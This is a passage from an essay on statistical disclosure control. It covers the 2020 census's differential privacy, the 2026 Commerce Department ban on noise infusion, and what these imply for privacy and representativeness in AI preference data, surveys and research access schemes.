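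2. It sets aside the figures it will publish exactly. These are the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student halls, in each block. How many people live in those buildings is not exact.
3. It divides the privacy budget among six levels (nation, state, county, tract, block group and block), and then among the questions at each level, such as total population or race by ethnicity.
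4. It counts the answers to each question at each level and adds random whole numbers to them, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. Some of the results are negative, and the counties no longer add up to their states.
5. It corrects the national figures first. A program looks for the set of counts $x$ that fits the noisy answers best, with no count below zero, and then rounds to whole numbers.
6. It holds the national figures fixed and corrects the states so that they add up to the nation, then the counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks. The result is a file with one artificial record per person, from which the ordinary census software makes the tables.

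For a noisy answer $m_j$ to question $j$, with noise of variance $\sigma_j^2$, the fifth step minimises

$$\sum_j \frac{\big(q_j(x)-m_j\big)^2}{\sigma_j^2} \quad \text{subject to } x \ge 0 \text{ and the exact figures},$$

where $q_j(x)$ is what the answer would be if $x$ were the truth. The less noise an answer has, the more it counts.

The third step determines how noisy each figure is. The Bureau keeps its accounts in a unit called rho ($\rho$), which gives a tighter total than epsilon when there are many questions. If a level gets a share $c$ of the budget and a question gets a share $d$ of that level's part, the noise has variance

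$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\rho\, c\, d}.$$

The privacy budget for data on people was $\rho = 2.56$. Counties received 10.9% of it, and 76.3% of that share went to the question about total population. The variance of the noise is therefore about 4.7, so the typical county total changes by about two people.

The Bureau could have added noise only to the block counts and summed them, but the errors would have accumulated. In a simple example from Abowd and colleagues, adding noise with a variance of 1 to each block's population gives the national total a variance of 5,892,698, or a typical error of about 2,400 people. Splitting the same budget equally among the six levels gives every level a variance of 6, or a typical error of two to three people, whether for a block or the whole country.

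The Census Bureau kept state populations exact because they decide how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, and the Constitution calls for an "actual Enumeration". Strictly, only the number of seats had to be right, but the Bureau thought exact populations were the clearest way to ensure this. It also kept the counts of buildings exact, since it treats them as public because local officials use them to correct its address list.

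### What an epsilon of 19.61 guarantees

The U.S. Census Bureau announced a total epsilon of 19.61 for the redistricting tables in *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021), made up of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. Both are well above 1, the usual mark of good protection. At 17.14, one person's answers can make a published result up to 28 million times as likely, so the limit by itself guarantees very little privacy. If an attacker thought that a claim about someone had odds of one to a million, the limit would allow the tables to raise those odds to 28 to one.

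The figure describes the worst case, in which the attacker already knows everything about everyone else and uses every table at once. Adding the two epsilons also slightly overstates the total, which is about 18 if the combined budget is converted in one step with the usual formula. Abowd and colleagues object to summarising the protection in any single epsilon. The official figure is calculated for a failure probability of one in ten billion, and allowing a higher probability would give a smaller epsilon.

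The protection also differs from one secret to another. Suppose an attacker knows everything about a woman except which block she lives in within her block group. The counts from the nation down to the block group are the same whichever block it is, so only the block counts can reveal it, and these received 4% of the budget. Leaving aside the counts published without noise, the usual formula gives an epsilon of about 3.2 for this secret. Under the trial settings of April 2021, when blocks received half of a smaller budget, it would have been about 7.5. So although the Bureau raised the total budget, it protected people's exact location better than under the trial settings, but protected their race less well.

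The guarantee does not cover the exact figures. Publishing a figure without noise is equivalent to giving it an unlimited budget, and the Bureau leaves these figures out of its accounts. A state's population reveals little about anyone, since an attacker would have to know about everybody else in the state to learn about one person from it. But the exact figures make the formal claim harder to interpret. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) treats them as an obstacle to fitting either the 2020 system or the older swapping method into the usual framework. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of redistricting, calls the system's overall guarantees "poorly understood".

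One smaller gap was that staff compared the finished file with the confidential one before release, which the strict theory doesn't allow, though they flagged no errors. Another was that the budget covered only the redistricting tables. The U.S. Census Bureau chose separate settings for the later tables on age and households, as it announced in *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census DHC*.

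The census method places a real but weak limit on privacy loss, and anyone can inspect the noise it adds. Before correction, the noise moved each of a block's 2,016 detailed counts by about three people, so a published count of one is poor evidence that a person with those characteristics lives there. An epsilon of 19.61 can't establish whether this stops actual attackers, so that has to be tested by experiment.

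### Errors from the noise and errors from the correction

The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, and its size doesn't depend on who lives in a place. The correction step then biases the counts because it doesn't allow any to fall below zero. If a hundred blocks have no residents of some type, noise pushes some of these counts up and others down. The correction resets the negative ones to zero, so the average rises. The totals for the larger areas containing these blocks are already fixed, so the extra people must be subtracted from larger counts elsewhere.

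Abowd and colleagues measured the effect by running the final system on 2010 data. Blocks with housing but no residents gained 2.7 people on average. Among blocks with more than 1,000 residents, half lost 26 people or more. Racially mixed areas tended to lose a few people to more uniform ones.

This bias arises because the Bureau required a file of whole people, which its existing software needed. The noisy counts themselves do not have it. The Bureau reduced the bias by fixing total populations first and then working out the detail. Without that change, the least diverse fifth of tracts would have gained an average of 0.34 people each, compared with 0.07 in the final version. Raising the privacy-loss budget by 10% cut errors by only about 3%. Abowd and Hawes conclude that an agency should design its tables and its privacy protection together, which the Bureau had not done.

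These errors matter more in smaller places. The privacy system's average error in a county's population was 1.75 people, compared with 117 and 964 in two simulations of ordinary census errors, such as missing people or counting them twice. This is strong evidence that noise did not ruin the county totals. In blocks, the privacy system's error was 4.8 people, comparable to the 1.5 and 5.4 in the simulations. The small errors in county totals are little evidence that tables of small groups within a county are accurate, because an error of a few people can be a large part of those counts.

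### How users changed the system

From October 2019 the Bureau released trial versions, made by running 2010 data through the current system, so that users could compare them with the published 2010 tables. It used old data for a technical reason as well, since adjusting the settings to suit the 2020 answers would itself have leaked information about them. The budget changed a great deal along the way:

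| Version | Total epsilon |
|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 6 |
| September and November 2020 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 | 12.2 |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 19.61 |

Users complained that the November 2020 files still had unacceptable errors. The U.S. Census Bureau replied in *New DAS Phase* that it had deliberately held the budget fixed while it improved the method, and would now let it rise. It then set a target with redistricting experts and the Justice Department, which enforces the Voting Rights Act. In areas of at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within five percentage points of the enumerated share at least 95% of the time. Staff ran the full system more than 600 times to find the smallest budget that met the target.

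The April 2021 version met the target, but users found new faults. Figures for tribal areas had become less accurate, and there were biases between large and small places and between mixed and uniform ones. Other users wanted better figures on race, towns and vacant homes. The Bureau regrouped blocks inside the system so that towns and tribal lands could be built from fewer pieces, changed the correction step and raised the privacy-loss budget. In the final settings, almost a third of the budget for people went on measuring how each state's population divides between tribal land and the rest. The final version met the five-point target even in towns of 200 to 249 people.

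Every change the Bureau listed in its June 2021 announcement made the data more accurate or less biased, partly because it set the privacy budget by fixing the accuracy it needed and then looking for the least privacy loss that would deliver it. It refused one request, for nearly perfect block figures, because granting it would have left no working protection. Users could identify towns with wrong figures, but no one could identify the people a smaller epsilon would have protected. The consultation probably improved the tables, but it gives little reason to think that an epsilon of 19.61 was the right limit on privacy loss.

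Abowd and Hawes admit that the Census Bureau handled some of this badly. It had never properly told users that earlier censuses also contained noise, and many objected to the noise in the 2020 census as though it were new.

### Noise without a formal guarantee

In 1970 and 1980 the Bureau withheld tables for small groups. Users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau found that withholding tables didn't fully protect people, so from 1990 it swapped household records instead. In 2000 and 2010 it concentrated on households that stood out from their neighbours. It exchanged each chosen household's record with that of a nearby one with the same numbers of people and adults, so both totals stayed exact in every block. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* gives a well-known case from the 2010 data, in which the Bureau swapped the record of a white couple living on Liberty Island, New York,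 with that of an Asian household.

The swapped tables looked like exact counts. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* confirms that the Bureau kept both the rate of swapping and its effect on accuracy secret. So nobody outside the Bureau can say how much less accurate the 2020 tables are than the 2010 tables. Errors are more visible in the 2020 tables, which may explain some of the anger at them.

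The Office for National Statistics used noise but no epsilon to protect the 2021 census of England and Wales. *Protecting personal data in Census 2021 results* (2023) explains that the office first looked for households with rare characteristics and swapped them with similar ones, nearly always in the same local authority. This changed the location of between 7% and 10% of households.

It then altered about 14% of the cells in a typical table by a small amount, using what it calls the cell key method. Every person's record has a permanent random number. Suppose a cell contains three people whose numbers are 17, 40 and 88. Their sum, 145, is the cell's key. In a prepared table, the adjustment for a count of 3 with a key of 145 might be minus one, so the published count would be 2. The same three people always produce the same published count, so an attacker can't remove the noise by repeating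 the query and averaging the results. If a fourth person joins them, the key changes and the noise may change too, so subtracting one total from the other is an unreliable way to learn about that person.

The third protection was a set of rules for the website where users build their own tables. For example, at least 40% of a table's cells must be above zero. If a table is too sparse in some areas, the site withholds it there and shows it elsewhere, whereas in 2011 a problem in a few areas would have blocked the table for the whole country.

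The British system avoided the American correction problem by tolerating small inconsistencies. Totals may differ slightly between tables, and the Office for National Statistics advises users to add up as few cells as possible. But it won't say how it decides which households are risky or how it matches them, in case this helps someone undo the protection. The system also sets no numerical limit on what a determined attacker could learn from all the tables together. The UK Statistics Authority says in *EAP215 Statistical Disclosure Control and Differential Privacy* (2024) that the balance between protection and usefulness usually rests on a "qualitative judgment of risk". Outsiders can't check that judgment as they can check the American calculations, though it may well be sound.

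### What carries over to preference data

A developer could easily adopt several of the Bureau's practices. It could state the epsilon for each dataset or model it releases, and whether that epsilon covers one label or everything a person contributed. It could publish the code that adds the noise. It could also choose the amount of noise by testing on an older or public set of preference labels before touching the new ones, and let outsiders examine a trial version. If it then trains a model on the new labels with differential privacy, the privacy loss from those labels occurs only once, during training, even if millions of people query the model afterwards.

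Developers would find the census's small errors harder to copy, because noise that is trivial in a large count can overwhelm a small one, such as the count of five Quakers in the county survey. The Bureau gets its large counts because the law requires it to count everyone and lets it compel people to answer. Developers have no such duty or power, and adding noise to volunteers' answers does not make them represent the people who didn't volunteer.

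The Bureau also knew which six redistricting tables it would produce before it divided the budget, and its geographic units nest inside one another. A developer seldom knows how it will use its labels next year, and the groups it cares about overlap. The nurse is a Catholic, a union member and a patient, and these groups don't fit into a single hierarchy like the Bureau's, which runs from nation to block. Every reuse of the labels adds to the total privacy loss, so a developer keeping to its stated epsilon would eventually have to stop using labels that were still valuable, and no equivalent of Title 13 would require it to stop.

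## The case for exact figures with less detail or restricted access

Many people who use official statistics would rather have fewer, accurate figures than many slightly wrong ones. The 2020 census tables list 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a New York village where almost everyone is a Hasidic Jew. Simon Kissane, who raised the case in the comments on Dwork's essay, doubted that these people exist but couldn't rule it out. The public can't tell whether they are converts, mistakes on the form or a product of the Bureau's noise.

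Coarsening makes figures less informative but keeps them true. If a town has four Quakers, an agency can publish "fewer than ten" instead of adding noise and publishing a false figure such as seven. On this view, an agency should publish only true figures, with too little detail to expose anyone, and let approved researchers see the full records when they need more. A developer could do the same with preference data. But people who prefer exact figures disagree about how much detail to give up for them, and some who fought the use of noise in the 2020 census now oppose the government's ban on it.

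### From Alabama's lawsuit to a government ban

Demographers were among the first to object to differential privacy. Steven Ruggles founded IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that distributes census records to researchers. In 2019 he and three colleagues warned that it could end six decades of free access to reliable census data. Ruggles also disputed the Bureau's evidence that its older tables were unsafe. His group thought the older protections had worked, but those protections included swapping, so the group was defending light noise rather than no noise.

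In March 2021, Alabama sued to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy in the redistricting tables. Federal law entitles states to "tabulations of population" for drawing districts, and Alabama argued that deliberately altered numbers didn't qualify. A state needs a figure for every block to draw districts, so withholding the figures that posed a privacy risk would not have helped Alabama. A three-judge court refused to block the method that June, and Alabama later dropped the case. Mapmakers across the country then used the noisy tables, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report from June 2026.

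The next suit came from America First Legal, a group co-founded by Stephen Miller, now President Trump's deputy chief of staff. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) gives its history. The plaintiffs filed in Florida in September 2025, challenging both differential privacy and imputation, the Bureau's practice of estimating missing data. The Bureau had used imputation for residents of places such as student halls and prisons. The plaintiffs wanted new 2020 results, although differential privacy had added no noise to the state populations. The Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, opposed them in court that December. On 3 February 2026 the court dismissed the case because it was filed too late. The group has since refiled, and its new case targets another statistical technique, presumably imputation.

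Neither court decided whether differential privacy was lawful. Four months after the Florida dismissal, the Commerce Department banned the method it had been defending.

### What the order forbids

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), known as DAO 216-26, took effect on 4 June. It binds the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national accounts. Both must prefer coarsening and may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely ruin the product. They may not use noise infusion in any statistical product.

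The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset and doesn't mention swapping or synthetic data. The Census Bureau counts both as noise in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*. So the ban covers both the 2020 method and the swapping the Bureau had used since 1990. The detailed rules come from the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, a 12-member internal committee that clears every official release.

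Some randomness is still allowed. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders told a conference of statisticians in August that probabilistic rounding remains permissible because it leaves the underlying records intact. If a town has four Quakers and the Bureau rounds to tens, it would publish 10 with a probability of 40% and 0 with a probability of 60%, which averages out at four. Leaving the records intact is a weak reason for treating rounding differently from adding a random number to a count, since that leaves them intact too. A better reason is that a reader who sees only multiples of ten knows not to trust the last digit, whereas a seven produced by adding noise looks like an exact count.

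The ban is also limited to official products. Outside researchers using the Bureau's confidential records may still publish results with noise in them, and so may Bureau staff in working papers, if they state that the views are their own.

### The Bureau's defence

The Bureau's leaders said that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users, and that this reduces public trust in the statistics. They described a trade-off between accuracy, detail and confidentiality. They argued that how to balance the three is a policy question, and the Department has now put accuracy first. George Cook, the acting director, added that the Bureau still reads its confidentiality law as forbidding any publication from which someone could reconstruct and identify a person's record. Hart (2026) reported in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the leaders also promised not to discontinue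 any data products.

Much of this is reasonable. Mathematics can show how much privacy a given amount of noise provides, but not how much a country should want. The Bureau made a policy choice when it set an accuracy target for the 2020 tables and accepted the resulting epsilon of 19.61. It also explained the noise badly, as Abowd and Hawes admit. Some statistics don't need noise. The Bureau already protects most of its main economic indicators by suppression, so the order hardly affects them.

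The weak point is that the order prescribes a method. The Department could have set an accuracy target and let its statisticians look for the best way to reach it. In August, at least three audience members objected that the agency's experts should choose the method, and Jarosz and colleagues say the panel replied with anecdotes rather than research. Kristen Eichamer, a spokesperson for the Department, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its products, but gave no examples when asked. The Data Foundation, a Washington research group, treats the order as partly a policy choice about acceptable risk, but warns that a policy can require more than a method can deliver.

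Coarsened figures are also not always more accurate than noisy ones. Suppose each of 100 towns has four Quakers. If the agency rounds each count to the nearest ten, every town's count becomes zero, and so does their sum. If it instead adds noise that typically moves each count by about two, the errors mostly cancel, and the sum will probably be within about 20 of the true 400. This holds only if the agency leaves negative counts alone, which the Bureau did not do in its final 2020 tables. Probabilistic rounding also gets the sum right on average, but with a typical error of about 50. The agency could publish an exact total for all 100 towns, but only if it knew in advance that someone would want that grouping.

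Dwork and her co-authors suspect the order has another motive. They quote a complaint from the Center for Renewing America, which Trump's budget director founded, that under differential privacy "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", meaning their citizenship. The order does not mention citizenship or immigration, and its motive has no bearing on whether coarsening works.

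A more concrete worry is that, according to Jarosz and colleagues, leaked plans for the 2030 census use the order as grounds for dropping questions on race and ethnicity. Dropping the questions would protect people better than any treatment of the answers, but nobody could then use the Bureau's figures to check whether a survey or a set of preference data includes enough people from a given racial or ethnic minority.

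The order has also alienated people who might have welcomed it. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), reports that even critics of the 2020 methods have "deep concerns" about it. In September IPUMS signed a letter from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, that blamed the order for delaying a major survey. The letter asked for the data, not repeal of the order, and it doesn't show what Ruggles himself thinks. But the order bans swapping as well as differential privacy, so it rules out the protections his group defended in 2019.

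### What coarse totals give away

Dwork and her co-authors use their example of beer companies to argue against coarsening in particular. Each total covers two companies so that no company's figure is published alone, yet the totals for South Bend, brewing and publicly owned companies are enough to work out that North Bend's brewery has 12 employees. The agency in the essay also publishes a total for bottling, which would be 13 with the same invented numbers.

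The agency could coarsen further. An attacker who tries every combination of four workforces that fits the published figures would learn this about the brewery:

| What the agency publishes | Possible size of the North Bend brewery |
|---|---|
| All five totals, exact | 12 |
| All five totals, rounded to the nearest ten | 8 to 16 |
| Exact totals, leaving out the publicly owned companies | 4 to 17 |
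| Exact totals for the two towns only | 0 to 17 |

Rounding protects the brewery less than one might expect, because the five rounded totals still constrain one another. Leaving out one total protects it more, but people who want to know about publicly owned companies then get no information.

The example is a slightly unfair test of coarsening. Dwork and her co-authors also repeat a simpler case from Nathan Goldschlag, in which the owner of one of a county's two breweries subtracts its staff from the county's total for brewing and learns how many people the other brewery employs. Each of the five totals in the example also covers only two companies, so none was safe to publish, and a careful agency would have withheld them all. Dwork and her co-authors conclude that without noise, elementary calculations destroy confidentiality. This is too strong, because Dinur and Nissim's theorem does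 not rule out publishing exact figures safely if an agency answers few enough questions.

However, such an agency must compare each new table with every table it has already published, including those that other teams made for other purposes. Differential privacy lets an agency add up the privacy loss across releases, but rounding and grouping do not. Suppression also requires an agency to hide extra cells, which can leave "cascading data gaps" across tables, as Quinterno (2026) warns in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*.

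### What has changed since June

The order's first visible effect was to delay figures from the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households every year about matters such as income, health insurance and the language they speak at home. The Census Bureau had released the survey's one-year figures in early September in each of the previous three years. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no date for the 2025 figures because it was still looking for a way to publish them that complied with the order. They came out on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual (Census Bureau, *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates*, 2026).

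Many users had expected to lose detail. In the forum thread *ACS Data Delay* (Jarosz, 2026), Mark Mather of the Population Reference Bureau wrote in September that some loss seemed unavoidable. But in *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), CTData, a Connecticut data organisation, compared a sample of the new tables, chosen for their small counts, with the same tables from 2021 to 2024 and found no conclusive evidence that any detail had been lost.

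This result mildly favours the order, but the test was easy. The one-year figures cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a few simpler tables, and they come from a sample, so a neighbour can't be sure that a particular household is in them. If the Bureau removed the noise and kept all the detail, that could mean either that the noise had given little protection or that people are now less well protected. CTData checked what the Bureau had published, but outsiders can't easily check how exposed the respondents are.

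The five-year figures will be a harder test, because they cover every community, however small. In North Carolina, Quinterno notes, 21% of counties have fewer than 20,000 residents and 59% of towns and cities have no more than 2,500. The five-year figures normally appear in December, but on 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was aiming for January 2027. They will show only part of the effect, because four of the five years of data went through the old protections. The five-year figures for 2029 will be the first entirely without noise.

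The consequences will probably be largest for the 2030 census, which the Bureau had planned on the assumption that it could use noise. It now intends to release a demonstration product in mid-2027 that includes a simulated version of the confidential file. Outsiders could then compare the product with that file to measure both its errors and how well it protects privacy. That would be an improvement on 2020, when they had to compare the trial versions with 2010 tables that already contained secret swaps.

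The last redistricting tables without noise date from 1980. They had less detail on race, did not count people of voting age, and covered blocks only in some areas. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, note that the Census Bureau itself has called the protections of that period insufficient. Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find heavily coarsened tables unusable. The ban on noise, which followed years of complaints about inaccurate redistricting data, may therefore leave states with much less data.

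### Secure research centres

People who need detail that the Bureau won't publish can apply to see the underlying records. The main route is through the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure sites that universities and Federal Reserve Banks host. A researcher proposes a project, passes a background check and swears an oath of confidentiality that carries the same penalties Bureau employees face. The researcher then works with detailed records on the Bureau's computers and can take away only results that staff have checked.

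Restricted access can be better for a specialist than any public table. A researcher studying Catholic nurses with bipolar disorder could link records, notice an error and correct it, none of which is possible with a table that groups nurses with all other health workers. The Bureau's leaders expect researchers to rely more on the centres that provide this access as public data become less detailed, and they plan to expand them.

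The centres do little for a small-town planner. APDU points to the cost, the bottlenecks and the distance, and notes that many rural communities have neither a centre nearby nor the staff to use one. Kansas has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people, and it seems unlikely that each would send someone to a secure room to find out how many children will start school. Such a system leaves many of the people who supplied the data without access to it.

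The results that leave a centre are published statistics too, so staff have to check each new table against those from earlier projects, and this gets harder as the tables accumulate. This is one reason it matters that outside researchers may still add noise.

### Anthropic's outside researchers

Access to AI companies' data is much newer. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first scheme of its kind. The groups were a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each used Clio to analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

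The researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the study. The researchers never saw the conversations, only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic has since published these aggregate results. This method restricted access and reduced detail but added no noise to the figures.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers are free to publish findings that embarrass the company. The terms are fairly generous, although the right to review accuracy could give a less friendly company broad power. Anthropic altered or removed some categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. It reports that this affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each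 study, and that it told the researchers which ones.

The groups asked questions that Anthropic would not have thought of. The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

Users are better protected in this scheme than respondents are in a census research centre, since no outsider reads their records. But Anthropic's partners could check much less than a census researcher, who can look at the records behind a category they suspect is wrong. The partners' percentages are exact only in the sense that nobody added noise to them. They count Claude's judgments, some of which will be wrong.

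The two also differ in who controls access. Federal law governs census records and punishes researchers who disclose them. Anthropic chose its three partners, wrote the contracts and can end the programme at any time. It found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not yet decided how far to expand it.

### What a coarse or closed preference dataset would allow

For some preference data, publishing only totals would cost a developer nothing. Suppose many people judge the same two answers to the same prompt, and $n_A$ of them prefer A while $n_B$ prefer B. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers, the quantity that training minimises is

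$$-\,n_A \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; n_B \log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

Fitting a standard reward model to a pair of answers requires only the number of people who preferred each one. In the county survey on assisted dying, 600 people wanted the chatbot to discuss the subject and 400 did not, so the best-fitting difference in reward is $\log(600/400)$, or about 0.41, regardless of who the 600 were. DPO needs only the same totals. A developer could therefore publish the prompts, answers and totals, keep the individual records private, and let anyone train a standard model exactly as if they had the full data.

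Rounding the totals works only when each prompt has many raters. If 12 people split eight to four, rounding to the nearest ten gives ten to zero, so a two-thirds majority looks unanimous. Rounding also fails when people write their own prompts, as Bai and colleagues' workers did. Only the nurse judged the two answers to her question about lithium and the strike, so the totals are one and zero, and her question reveals far more about her than the totals do. Replacing the question with "employment rights" would protect her but leave nothing to train on.

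Coarse data would be less useful for representing small groups. The totals above cover everyone together, so a developer who wants to know what Quakers prefer needs separate totals for Quakers. If the developer withholds only the Quaker figure, readers can recover it by subtracting the other denominations from the overall total. The developer would therefore have to withhold the figure for a second denomination too, perhaps one large enough to publish safely. Outsiders could still confirm that the survey had the right shares of men and women or of broad age groups, but they would have to trust the developer about the minorities.

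A secure centre could fill that gap. An auditor with access to the full records could count the Quakers, check whether the reward model predicts their choices as well as it predicts other people's, and publish only the result. Regulators or academics could do this for commercial datasets that companies are unlikely to release. An audit wouldn't reduce the data the company collects and keeps, and most people affected by the model would have to rely on the auditor.

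It would be harder to let researchers take away a model they had trained there. Staff can read a table before it leaves the building, but they can't read the billions of numbers that make up a language model, and researchers have shown that such models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word. To release the model safely, the centre would probably need to add noise during training, even if every table it published was exact.

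## The case for asking a consenting sample

A developer could ask the nurse for her opinion instead of collecting her chat, and would then have no chat to blur, add noise to or lock in a secure centre. A survey might show her and a few thousand others an invented message from a worker considering a strike, with several possible answers, and ask which one a chatbot should give. Her choice would still hint at her politics, but the record would contain nothing about lithium. She would know she was taking part in research, and she could skip the question.

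Asking might also produce better data. Researchers can choose a sample that matches a population, including people who never use chatbots. They can also ask everyone the same question, whereas they can't tell from the nurse's chat whether hospital managers would have picked the other answer.

Researchers can also ask people what they think of their own behaviour. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a South Korean user describes talking to Claude more while a friendship was under strain. The user now calls this a stupid choice, because they lost the friend as a result. In the chat logs from that time, the user would probably have looked satisfied.

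### Ratings joined to profiles

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They collected the data in late 2023, so the 21 models they tested are obsolete, but their findings about the people are more lasting. Participants earned £9 an hour and took about 70 minutes, so each received roughly £10.50.

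In an opening survey, participants scored the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and wrote in their own words how an AI should behave. Most then held six conversations, two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something that people around them disagree on. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a sliding scale and continued with the highest-rated model. A pseudonym links each rating to the participant's profile. For the UK and the US, the researchers also recruited samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, which required at least 300 people per sample.

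Participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, scoring the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed more about whether an AI should reflect their own values, with scores that averaged 54 and spread widely on both sides. They also disagreed about which models they preferred. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared.

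Participants' profiles explained some of the differences in which answers they liked. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. But Kirk and colleagues found that participants who asked near-identical questions, such as whether God exists, still liked different answers. A sample that matches the census on age and ethnicity may therefore not match the population's values.

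The project also tested what happens when a small group chooses one model for everyone. Larger random groups usually chose better than smaller ones. Groups of 100 white Americans chose well for the US sample as a whole, so a developer that checked only average satisfaction would not have noticed that their choices left non-white participants worse off than those of representative groups of 100.

The priorities participants stated in the survey only weakly matched what they rewarded in conversation. This could mean that survey answers are unreliable, as people who trust behaviour will conclude, but it could equally mean that a rating made in the moment is a poor guide to what someone values. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task may have contributed. PRISM doesn't show which explanation is right, but it measured both kinds of preference with consent, so researchers can study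 the gap without reading anyone's private chats.

### Giving people real alternatives

The options a rater is given limit how much a preference label can reveal. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every option is secular, a religious rater can only pick the least bad, and the label doesn't record what she wanted.

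*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the team at Meta, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each, three of which the team had selected to express different values. Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts that political scientists use to map values worldwide: tradition and religion against secular reasoning, or economic and physical security against self-expression.

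In all five countries, people's choices varied widely on both contrasts. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

Behavioural data have the same defect. Users can complain or rephrase, but they mostly react to answers the model was already likely to give. A researcher can change which answers people see. When Zhang and colleagues at Meta told a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from an average of 15% to 60%. They also fine-tuned models on both kinds of sets, with an AI judge picking the answers that fitted a given value. The usual sets barely moved the models towards that value, while models trained on the more varied sets beat the originals in roughly 70%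 to 90% of comparisons.

The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons (PRISM has 27,172) from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and the median rater made 67. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how people disagree about a prompt.

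This overlap matters because raters often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had people re-examine some of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues released in 2022. Where these people disagreed, the main reasons were that they differed in how strictly they applied the same standards (37%), used different standards (29%) or faced a subjective question (28%). Some of the original labels were probably arbitrary because raters couldn't say that both answers were bad, which a better questionnaire can also fix.

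### Matching a sample to a country

Pollsters use quotas to limit how many people of each kind they recruit, so that graduates, for example, don't fill the places meant for everyone else. They then weight the responses to correct any remaining imbalance.

Suppose 30% of a country's adults are graduates, but a sample of 1,000 contains 600. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.5 (30% divided by 60%) and everyone else gets 1.75 (70% divided by 40%). If 40% of graduates and 70% of the others want chatbots to discuss assisted dying, the raw result is 52% in favour and the weighted result is 61%. The correction costs precision, because the sample now relies heavily on 400 people. With weights $w_i$, the sample is about as precise as a random one of size

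$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which here is 727.

Anthropic (2026) used both stages in the first Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. YouGov ran it in November and December 2025 with members of its online panel, who have signed up to answer surveys. YouGov set quotas in every state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, then weighted the answers to match the population on those traits and on state.

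The reported margin of error is 0.6 percentage points. A purely random sample of that size would have a margin of about 0.43, so the weighted sample is about as precise as a random one half its size, probably because the design gave small states far more than their share of respondents. Within New York, where 1,902 people answered, weighting reduced the effective sample size by only about a quarter.

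The survey found wide agreement, and people differed mainly in how strongly they felt. The most common fear was that AI will take jobs, which worried 64% of respondents (67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans). Curing diseases such as cancer was among the top three hopes of 48%. Some 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about it.

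These questions were broad, and the Meta study's results suggest that people who agree that AI threatens jobs may still disagree about what a chatbot should tell a striking nurse. The Public Record also included people who don't use AI, 70% of whom worried about job losses, compared with 54% of people who use AI at work every day. A company that heard only from its users would have underestimated how common this worry was.

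### Interviews with 80,508 users

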